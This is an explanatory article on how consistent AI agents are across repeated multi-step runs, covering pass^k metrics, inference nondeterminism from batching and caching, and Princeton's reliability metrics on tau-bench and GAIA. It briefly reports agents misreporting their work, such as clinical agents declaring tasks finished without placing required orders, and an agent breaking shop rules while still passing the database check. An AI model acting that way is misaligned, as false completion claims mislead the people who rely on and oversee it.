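# How stable and trustworthy are AI agents on multi-step tasks?

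## What is a stable agent, and how does it differ from an accurate one?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search function or a booking database, and to a program that lets it act repeatedly until a task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers' questions, fix software and search the web. Developers usually judge an agent by its accuracy, which is the share of tasks it completes in a fixed test set called a benchmark.

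That share does not measure how consistently an agent succeeds. An agent may complete a booking today and fail at the same booking tomorrow. It may succeed when the customer writes "Friday morning" and fail on "Friday AM", or manage five-step tasks and fail at fifty-step ones. A stable agent gets consistent results when a task is repeated or changed in ways that shouldn't matter. A stable agent can still be wrong. For example, an agent that refuses every refund, whether or not it is due, is perfectly stable. Reliability is a broader property that also includes whether an agent fails in ways people can predict.

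*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how aviation and nuclear engineers learned, over decades of operation, accidents and regulation, to treat reliability as separate from average performance. A reactor's protection system has to respond the same way every time, and aviation regulators set stricter limits for worse failures, down to about one catastrophe per billion flight hours. A system can perform well on average and still not meet either requirement. The paper then proposes twelve reliability metrics for AI agents.

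### How an agent changes a flight booking

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline help desk. The agent gets a rule book and 13 tools, and a second language model plays the customer. Suppose the passenger on reservation 4WQ150, a business-class trip from Dallas to Los Angeles, asks to fly out on 23 May instead of 22 May.

The scaffold is the program around the model that passes it instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. It acts first, assembling the context, which is all the text that goes into the model: the rule book, the tool descriptions and the passenger's message. The model then produces output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable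 token, and higher values give less probable tokens a larger chance.

A sensible first output is a tool call, a line of structured text that gives a function's name and its arguments. Here the function is `get_reservation_details` and the argument is the reservation number, 4WQ150. The model has no direct access to the database, so the scaffold runs the function and adds the reply (flight HAT170, business class, 22 May) to the context. The model then runs again and produces a second call, `search_direct_flight`, for 23 May. The reply lists flights, prices and free seats. The agent offers these to the passenger, who accepts, and then calls `update_reservation_flights`, the only call in the sequence that changes anything. The passenger has no further requests, so the task ends.

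One complete attempt like this is a run, and its full record is a trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write a trajectory of K steps as a chain:

C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C₁ is the opening context, each G is something the model generated, each R is a reply from the environment, and ⊕ means "followed by". Everything to the left of a given G was in the context that produced it. (That holds for scaffolds that only ever add text. Some shorten the history as it grows.)

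The steps depend on each other, and here a single field in the first reply determines the rest of the run. If that reply had shown a basic economy ticket, the airline's rules would have forbidden the change, and the correct response would have been to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook. The model's own output also influences its later steps, and repeated runs of the same task tend to diverge very early.

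### Variation, sensitivity and decline

People call an agent "unreliable" for at least three different reasons, and an agent can have any one of them without the others.

Variation is the difference between runs that use the same instruction, tools and settings, and its opposite is consistency. Bjarnason and colleagues measured variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times per setup. The best and worst scores for each setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, because rounding and the batching of requests on the hardware still shift the probabilities slightly.

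The spread can be much larger. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that trace software faults to their cause, one agent using a weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs. Across the methods tested on that model, about a third of the cases were solved in some runs but not in others. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), 22.5% of model-task pairs on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, had similarly mixed outcomes. The average score over the whole benchmark hides most of these changes, because tasks that go from solved to unsolved are offset by tasks that go the other way.

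Sensitivity describes how an agent responds when something changes. A perturbation is a change to the instruction, a tool reply or the environment that should not affect the correct outcome: "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or a database that returns the price before the departure time. Robustness is how well the agent maintains its performance under perturbations. A consistent agent can still be fragile, because it might give the same correct result in every run with one wording and the same wrong result in every run with another. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures recovery from faults, such as a tool timing out, separately from tolerance of rewording.

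Decline is the fall in success as tasks get longer. It can occur without randomness or a perturbation, since an agent could fail every fifty-step task in the same way each time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) treats decline as a separate property to measure. In its experiments, which covered 23,392 attempts, reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks grew longer and more complex.

A fixed test set scored once measures none of the three. Each task is run once, with one wording and in one environment, so the result can't show whether the agent would succeed again or under different conditions. The final percentage also pools short tasks with long ones, if the set includes long ones. A developer could improve on this without extra runs by reporting a separate score for each task length. *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, compares the practice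 to testing a car once in perfect weather and declaring it safe.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures summarize an agent's results over repeated runs. Let p be the chance that an agent solves a particular task in one attempt, and assume that attempts are independent.

- pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, which is p, averaged over the tasks.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k, averaged over the tasks.
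- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k, averaged over the tasks.

Researchers in code generation were already using pass@k, which makes sense there because they can generate many programs and use automatic tests to pick out one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with tau-bench in June 2024, reasoning that a customer service agent gets no second chance and has to handle the same request correctly for one customer after another. Their best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

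Two hypothetical agents, each given the same ten tasks, show what the new measure adds. Agent A always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| pass^5 | 80% | about 33% |

For A, eight tasks contribute 1 to the average and two contribute 0, whatever k is. For B, every task contributes 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, when k is 5.

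Which agent is better depends on the job. B is better when someone can easily check the results and throw away the bad ones, because it is nearly perfect after five tries, while A will never solve its last two tasks. But B is dangerous when each attempt moves money or cancels a seat. A's owner can find the two bad tasks and route them to a person. Rabanser and colleagues stress this difference between agents of equal accuracy. The advantage is smaller in practice because real customers bring requests that were not in the test, and the owner has to work out which of them resemble the two failures.

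Raising a published score to the power k generally gives the wrong value for pass^k. As Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, each task's success rate p must be raised to the power k before averaging. For agent A, raising the average score instead gives 33%, when the correct value is 80%. A pass@1 of 80% only limits pass^5 to between 33% and 80%. It cannot be lower because p^k is convex, so the average of the powers is at least the power of the average. It cannot be higher because p^k never exceeds p. Agent B is at the bottom of that range and agent A is at the top.

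Real agents fall between A and B. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the coding model DeepSWE-preview, which had a pass@1 of 34.4% in one of their scaffolds. With that pass@1, an agent like B would have a pass^5 of about 0.5%, and one like A would have 34.4%. They measured a pass^5 of 15.5% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. Devstral-2, a stronger model, had a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Its pass^5 could have ranged from 10% for an agent like B to 63.5% for one like A, so it was much closer to A.

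Milletarì and Kundu's framework also shows exactly why one run per task cannot distinguish A from B. It splits the variance of the results into a part due to differences between tasks and a part due to chance within a task. These parts are 0.16 and 0 for A, and 0 and 0.16 for B. The total is the same, and a single attempt per task measures only the total.

Agent B also shows how random variation between runs can be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. Two runs of B on the same task have different outcomes 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A researcher who ran B once with the original instructions and once with reworded ones would see the outcome change on about a third of the tasks, even if the wording had no effect. Testing for robustness therefore requires repeated runs with each version of the instructions.

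Researchers don't know p in practice, so they estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, c of which succeed. The standard formula takes every group of k runs and computes the fraction in which all k succeeded. A task with 8 successes in 10 runs has 252 groups of five, of which 56 contain no failure, so the estimate is 22%. Raising the observed rate of 0.8 to the fifth power would give 33%, but that method is too high on average, because an observed rate above p raises the result more than one equally far below p lowers it. With agent B, some tasks would show nine or ten successes in ten runs, and over many tasks the formula's estimates would average the correct 33%.

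A pass^k score also depends on what the benchmark holds fixed. In tau-bench, the task and database stay the same across runs, but the simulated customer phrases its messages differently each time because it runs at temperature 1.0, while the agent runs at temperature 0. The score therefore reflects both the agent's own variation between runs and some sensitivity to the customer's wording.

Faulty tasks also distort measurements of stability. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid after earlier revisions. In some, the customer's instructions didn't specify which payment card to use, so success depended on a guess, and the resulting variation looks the same as inconsistency in the agent. The scoring also discarded attempts in which the model persistently returned nothing or malformed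 tool calls. When those attempts were counted as failures, one small model's airline score dropped from 93% to 29%, while strong models' scores barely changed. Under the corrected scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 81% and 87% in the three areas of the English benchmark, so GPT-4o's figures from 2024 are out of date.

### A different path or a different result

Two trajectories on the same task can differ and both succeed. In one run the agent looks up the passenger's profile before the reservation, and in the next it goes straight to the reservation, but the passenger leaves on 23 May in both. The first place where two trajectories differ is their divergence point. An outcome flip, where one run succeeds and the other fails, may or may not follow.

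Tau-bench's scoring allows for this. It compares the database at the end of a run with the one correct final state, and checks that the customer received any required information. The agent can make read-only calls in any order. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also distinguishes between a transcript and an outcome. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

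Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave agents identical requests repeatedly and compared their tool calls. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87) and varied more in the arguments they supplied (0.69). When the order of tools was consistent, 90.2% of the results were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was not. This difference does not show that varying the order causes failure, since a hard task could easily produce both. Variation in the arguments had no significant link with correctness.

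The second result does not carry over to every kind of call. Rewording a search may return the same flights, but changing the date in `update_reservation_flights` puts the passenger on a different plane. Yao and colleagues found that wrong arguments and wrong information given to the customer made up 55% of GPT-4o's failures in the retail tasks, often when the agent had used the right tool.

How an agent reaches a result can matter even when the result is right. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could break the shop's rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass the database check. Conversely, Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in tau-bench's successor in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to reach a better solution for the customer, but failed the test as written.

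## How can one different word early in a run change the result?

Two runs can diverge at any token where two candidates are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They put the same question to the same model at temperature 0 under different server configurations. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, so the answer continued with "know". In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the answer continued with "have".

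Two different words can each begin a good sentence. The chosen word becomes part of the context from which the model computes every later probability, so the two texts diverge. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this divergence in *LLM-42*. They generated 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then under ordinary server traffic, and compared the two versions of each answer. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but most pairs differed again almost immediately after it.

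In an agent, the altered text may lead to a different tool call, which returns a different reply. The scaffold adds that reply to the context, so the two runs now differ in the facts available to the model as well as in phrasing. The model then bases its next plan and tool call on those facts.

### A repair that split at token 94

Bjarnason and colleagues traced this sequence in a pair of runs of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. In both runs, the agent had to change `Paginator`, a class that divides a long list into pages in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The change had to let a program loop over the pages directly.

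The first 93 tokens of the model's output were identical in both runs. At token 94, the first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run's opening tool call then searched for text in a single file, whose location the model had assumed, while the second run's call searched the whole directory.

In the first run, the agent reached the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place. This broke the file's syntax, and the repair failed. In the second run, the agent examined more of the code, found the correct place and passed the tests.

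One pair of runs can't prove that the wording caused the failure. Both runs reached the right file, and the first went wrong only later. Qwen3-32B also solved only 16% of the benchmark's tasks in this scaffold, so another run that began with "Let me check" might well have failed too. A better test would restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tests the effect of changing a single token in ordinary text. It compares the outcomes that follow a model's original token with those that follow a substitute. A token is a "forking token" if replacing it shifts the distribution of outcomes by more than a set amount. Many words have harmless substitutes, so most differences between two runs need not be forks.

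*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples of a fork, all from school mathematics problems. The researchers compared a small Llama model's normal answers with its answers after they had weakened its built-in preference for common words. In each problem, the two answers were identical until they differed at a single token, and only the altered model reached the right result. In one, the normal model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and left the birthday host out of the count, while the altered model wrote "invited" there and counted the host. The normal model had ranked the better token second or third. However, the alteration stayed on for the rest of the answer, so the single token may not fully explain the correct results.

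### Why temperature 0 does not give identical runs

Output often varies between runs even at temperature 0, although many developers expect it to be identical. The software makes no random choices at that setting, but the probabilities change slightly from run to run.

The difference starts with rounding. Computers store these values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, then adds the resulting 8 to 1000, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010, so the total depends on the order of addition. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He repeatedly shuffled and added eight numbers whose true sum is zero, and got 102 different totals.

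A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, so changing the order of addition can change the final probabilities. Horace He shows that the operations that produce a model's output rarely depend on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first, although people often blame this for changes in the order. When he multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, he got exactly the same bits every time.

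The order of addition changes because of other people's requests. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The GPU runs small programs called kernels, and many kernels divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. With a small batch, a kernel may split one long sum across several cores to keep them all busy, then add the partial totals. The rounding in a user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control.

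How much the server configuration changes a model's answers depends on numerical precision. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits, one reasoning model's answers to over 90% of 500 mathematics problems diverged between configurations. With the 32-bit format FP32, its answers to 2.2% of the problems diverged.

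Across the configurations, the same model's accuracy on AIME'24, a competition test, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. That test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the 500-problem set, the standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point. Most of the divergent answers there evidently cancelled out or ended in the same result.

Computing everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the model's weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. In their tests this kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

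Users can't run some models at temperature 0. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a small GPT-5 model rejecting every temperature except the default of 1.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

In an experiment in He's essay, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It received 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

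All 1,000 texts matched for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. Those 8 texts account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct versions, so at least 72 came from later differences among the texts that said "Queens".

The lab then replaced the kernels with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in batch size had caused the variation, because the replacement addressed only batch size.

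The fix made the server slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with its default kernels. It took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one component. In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another serving program, using the same approach.

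Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown from SGLang's deterministic mode when a server handles mixed traffic. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed and rechecks short stretches of it using a fixed order of addition. If a token doesn't match, the server resumes from the last token that matched. More than half of the requests never needed correction, and requests that don't need determinism can skip the check.

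*CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to control its size, so that ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than batch-invariant serving. Determinism therefore slows serving less than it did when He's essay was published, at least on servers designed for it.

Deterministic modes still don't work for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested those of vLLM and SGLang by comparing logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities, while varying the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and whether it reused earlier work. With Llama 3.1-8B, vLLM's mode produced matching logits in every comparison. With Gemma 3-4B, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every category of test. Vosti, the researchers' own serving program, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically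 that its scheduling and caching don't affect the logits. Vosti ran faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's.

Even a fully batch-invariant server can give different output on a different type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this by restricting all arithmetic to one standardized operation that every GPU must round the same way.

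### Caching and compressed models

Prefix caching is a further source of variation in agents. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the whole history of the run again, so the server has already processed most of the text. To avoid repeating that work, the server keeps its intermediate results for the earlier text and reuses them. Most serving programs do this by default. Reuse changes how the server groups its calculations, and therefore how it rounds, even though it should make no difference to the output.

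In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) isolated this effect by setting the temperature to 0 and sending requests one at a time to rule out batching. The agents did 80 tool-use tasks, each with about ten requests to the model. With caching off, repeated runs matched on all 277,280 tokens, across ten combinations of model, precision and serving program.

With caching on, the model Qwen2.5-7B departed from its uncached trajectory in 37.4% of tasks when it used 16-bit weights. Many people who run models on their own machines use quantization, which compresses the weights to fewer bits. With four-bit weights, the trajectory changed in 82.5% of tasks.

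In one pass through the tasks with four-bit weights, only 65 of about 9,000 compared tokens flipped, and each flip was the first difference in one of the 65 tasks that diverged. None of the 8,038 tokens that led the runner-up by more than three logits flipped. A lead that large makes a token at least 20 times as probable as the runner-up. Five of the nine tokens with a lead below 0.03 logits flipped.

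Quantization could produce more flips either by creating more near-ties or by making the rounding differences larger. Patodiya found that near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common with three-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, while the cache's effect on the lead was almost five times as large. Divergence fell back to 33.4% when the four-bit weights were run through the 16-bit kernels, so most of the extra divergence came from the kernels that compute with compressed weights. Patodiya tested only llama.cpp, and other serving programs may behave differently.

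Long runs also have more chances for a flip. On single mathematics questions with 16-bit weights, caching changed only 3.5% of the answers. At that rate, ten independent requests would produce at least one change in 30% of tasks, not far below the 37.4% for agents. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the number of requests explains much of the gap between 3.5% and 37.4%.

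The agents solved too few tasks, between 1% and 19% depending on the configuration, to show whether the changed text led to wrong results. On the mathematics questions, caching changed whether the answer was correct in 20 of 1,300 comparisons. The cached version was correct in 13 of those 20 and wrong in seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. Average accuracy barely moved, even though many texts changed.

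An engineer who replays a failed run to debug it may not see the failure again, because the server's cache now holds something else. Clearing the cache between test runs solves this for a fixed sequence of requests, and restarting the server to do so took only 2.2 seconds. Turning caching off tripled the average time per request, from 0.29 to 0.87 seconds.

### 60,000 attempts at software repair

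The Django case comes from the SWE-Bench-Verified study by Bjarnason and colleagues, which collected 60,000 trajectories from three models in two scaffolds. Single-run scores within one setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a new agent beats an old one by two or three points in one run each, it may have been lucky, and researchers need repeated runs to tell.

The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training in coding) and Devstral-2 from the French company Mistral. All three are open models from 2025, well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over to current agents. The two scaffolds were nano-agent, a minimal program that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train the model.

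The table shows the results in nano-agent, with the standard deviation between runs after each score. The higher temperature is the one each model's developers recommend.

| Model and temperature | Tasks solved | Median first difference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | token 5 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | token 56 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | token 9 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | token 32 |

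Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference between runs by only a few dozen tokens, in trajectories many thousands of tokens long. It did not make the scores steadier. DeepSWE-preview solved about a third fewer tasks at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 solved about 64% at either temperature. Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor way to make an agent consistent.

When an agent attempted the same task repeatedly, the result often depended on chance. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview succeeded on all five attempts for 15.5% of tasks (pass^5) and on at least one for 52.9% (pass@5), so on about 37% of tasks some attempts succeeded and others failed. Chance also mattered at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym gained 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, the largest such gain in the study.

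Nearly all pairs of runs split within the first 1% of the trajectory, including pairs in which both runs succeeded, so an early split alone is little help in predicting the result. Bjarnason and colleagues expect small differences to matter more in longer runs, but they did not compare variation across task lengths. Tools may also have contributed to the differences between runs, since a command can return different output or take longer the second time.

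*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of agents that handle clinical requests, looked at actions instead of tokens. It reports that repeated runs typically split at the first step in three of four test conditions. With one Llama model, 26 of the repeated tasks had some runs that placed an order and others that placed none. In 61 of the 72 runs without an order, the agent declared that it had finished. A hospital checking only for crashes or error messages would have missed those omissions.

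Some agents vary less than this. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents on 20 questions, five times each, at temperature 0 and counted the distinct sequences of actions. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 sequences per question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.0, so they took essentially the same actions every time. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased all three averages and left accuracy unchanged.

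### Why a repeatable agent can still be unstable

Even if a company fixes all of this and runs its booking agent on a deterministic server, the agent could still get "Friday morning" right every time and "Friday AM" wrong every time.

Such an agent meets the formal definition of determinism that Qin and colleagues propose. The definition requires two requests with the same model, server configuration, prompt and starting state for the random draws to produce bit-for-bit identical logits and the same tokens. It allows temperatures above 0 because a computer can repeat its "random" draws exactly from the same starting state. It doesn't cover what happens when the prompt changes, and Qin and colleagues point out that a deterministic system can still produce wrong output.

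In Patodiya's experiments, when the cache started in the same state each time, both the cached and uncached answers to 100 mathematics questions repeated exactly across three separate sessions. With four-bit weights, the cached answers still differed from the uncached ones on 43 of the questions. Each procedure was deterministic, but a change in rounding was enough to produce different text.

A reworded instruction changes the model's input, so there is no reason to expect determinism to keep the result the same. Bjarnason and colleagues cite studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation, letter case or the order of examples substantially changed models' performance, even though the meaning stayed the same.

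Determinism can make an unstable agent look better in tests. If the task and the tool replies stay fixed, a deterministic agent gets the same result on every attempt, so its pass^k equals its pass@1 for any k. The company would see perfect consistency because the test repeats one wording, even though its customers phrase the same request in many ways.

Determinism makes the instability easier to study because an engineer can replay a failure exactly. If the result changes after an edit to one word, the edit must be the cause. But that single comparison doesn't show that the new word is worse, since any edit might have led the agent to take different steps. To find out, the engineer has to try many wordings and compare how often each kind succeeds.

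## How is an agent's reliability measured?

To compare how stable two agents are, researchers have to decide what to repeat, what to change and how to turn the results into numbers. The fullest proposal comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who released it in February 2026 and revised it for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Their survey of safety-critical industries led them to four dimensions:

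- Consistency: does the agent behave the same way when nothing changes?
- Robustness: does it keep succeeding when the wording, the data format or the tools change?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match its results?
- Safety: how often does it break a rule, and how much harm follows?

Safety here covers damage done during legitimate work, such as charging a customer the wrong amount, but not deliberate misuse.

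### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

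Every agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and shorthand such as "flight @ 11am". A fault injector disrupted 20% of tool calls with faults such as timeouts and server errors. Another program changed data formats, so that `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules.

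All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The ranges below come from the project's results page, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and use each agent's average score across the two benchmarks.

| Metric | How to compute it | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed | 0.55–0.87 |
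| Action mix | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the runs' action frequencies | 0.77–0.90 |
| Action order | 1 − average edit distance between the runs' action sequences, as a share of the longer one | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resource consistency | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and so on | 0.68–0.81 |
| Fault robustness | accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
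| Environment robustness | accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of tasks with similar confidence | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
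| Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Compliance | share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that had one | 0.39–0.88 |

### Do repeated runs agree?

Outcome consistency is one minus twice the chance that, of two runs of the same task, one succeeds and the other fails. It is 1 when a task's runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 when they split evenly. Agent A, which always solves the same eight tasks in ten, scores 1. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8, so two runs of a task have different outcomes 32% of the time, and it scores 1 − 0.64, or 0.36.

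Testing with only a few runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true score of 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so its measured score is always higher. It scores 0.04 on a 3–2 split (20 times in 32), 0.36 on a 4–1 split (10 in 32) and 1 on a unanimous result (2 in 32), for an average of 0.2. In general, an agent with true score C averages C + (1 − C)/K over K runs, so agent B would average 0.49 over five runs instead of 0.36. Multiplying the observed score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1 removes the bias.

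The number of runs therefore matters when comparing scores, and the published results don't all seem to use five. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% on 26 tasks. That matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs per task. Five runs per task would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. With three runs, the coin-flipping agent averages 0.33. Correcting for this lowers GPT-5.5's outcome consistency from 0.83 to about 0.74. The same correction lowers the earlier model's score in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* from 0.80 to 0.69.

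An error in the preprint's formula had the opposite effect. It gave a score of zero to any task whose runs didn't all succeed or all fail, so a task that succeeded four times in five scored the same as one that succeeded half the time. Four readers independently noticed the error, and Rabanser and colleagues replaced the formula. Scores from before the correction are much lower and aren't comparable with current ones.

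Even with the corrected formula, the range of 0.55 to 0.87 means two runs of the same task ended differently about 10% of the time for the steadiest agent and 30% for the least steady.

The two trajectory metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs of the same task. Suppose an agent changes a booking by looking up the passenger, the reservation and the flights, in that order, and then updating the ticket. In a second run, it looks up the reservation before the passenger. It uses each tool equally often in both runs, so the action mix scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four steps, so the action order scores 0.5.

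All 15 agents scored higher on action mix than on action order, by 0.09 to 0.19. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as "what but not when" and attribute it to unstable planning. The metrics would produce some gap anyway, because swapping two steps lowers only the order score, while adding a new kind of step lowers both. The two scores also use different scales, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The paper's definition compares all of a task's runs, while the one in Princeton University's *Methodology* compares only the successful ones, which leaves out the erratic actions of failed runs.

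Costs varied a good deal. A resource score of 0.81 means that costs typically varied by about 21% around the mean, and a score of 0.68 means about 39%. Most agents' costs were also harder to predict on GAIA's more difficult questions.

An agent's measured consistency can vary greatly with the kind of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on tau-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Tau-bench has a small set of tools and a fixed database, while a GAIA agent can search the web in many different ways.

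### Faults, formats and rewording

The robustness metrics are ratios. If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% with reworded instructions, its prompt robustness is 0.9.

Technical failures made little difference to most agents. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or more for fault robustness, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for that test. Agents were more sensitive to rewording, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents can handle technical failures but have trouble with changes in phrasing.

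The fault test may have been easier than it sounds. In the paper's pseudocode, the injector retries a disrupted call up to three times before it returns an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time. If the experiments ran that code, about 2% of tool calls returned an error to the agent, not 20%, and a run of ten calls had a one-in-five chance of containing any error. High scores would then partly reflect the injector's retries instead of the agent's ability to recover.

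Another weakness is that some of the rewordings change the task. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In one of GPT-4o's rewordings, the customer already names France and Paris, which removes two reasoning steps. Easier versions like this can offset harder ones and make an agent look more robust. The automatic filter caught only leftover formatting and very short texts.

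A ratio of accuracies can also hide changes in the results of individual tasks. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 8 out of ten with the original wording and tasks 3 to 10 with the new wording. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so its robustness is a perfect 1, yet the results of four tasks changed. Reporting the number of changed results would reveal this, and the number that change between identical runs would provide a baseline.

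Robustness ratios are hard to interpret for weak agents because these agents have few successes to lose. The agent with the lowest prompt robustness on GAIA, 0.66, had an accuracy of 12.9%, so rewording the prompts lowered its accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. An agent with a better ratio, 0.77, lost about 16 points because it started at 68.5%. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an overall robustness of 0.98 for the model, which solved 20.5% of the tasks. That is slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.97.

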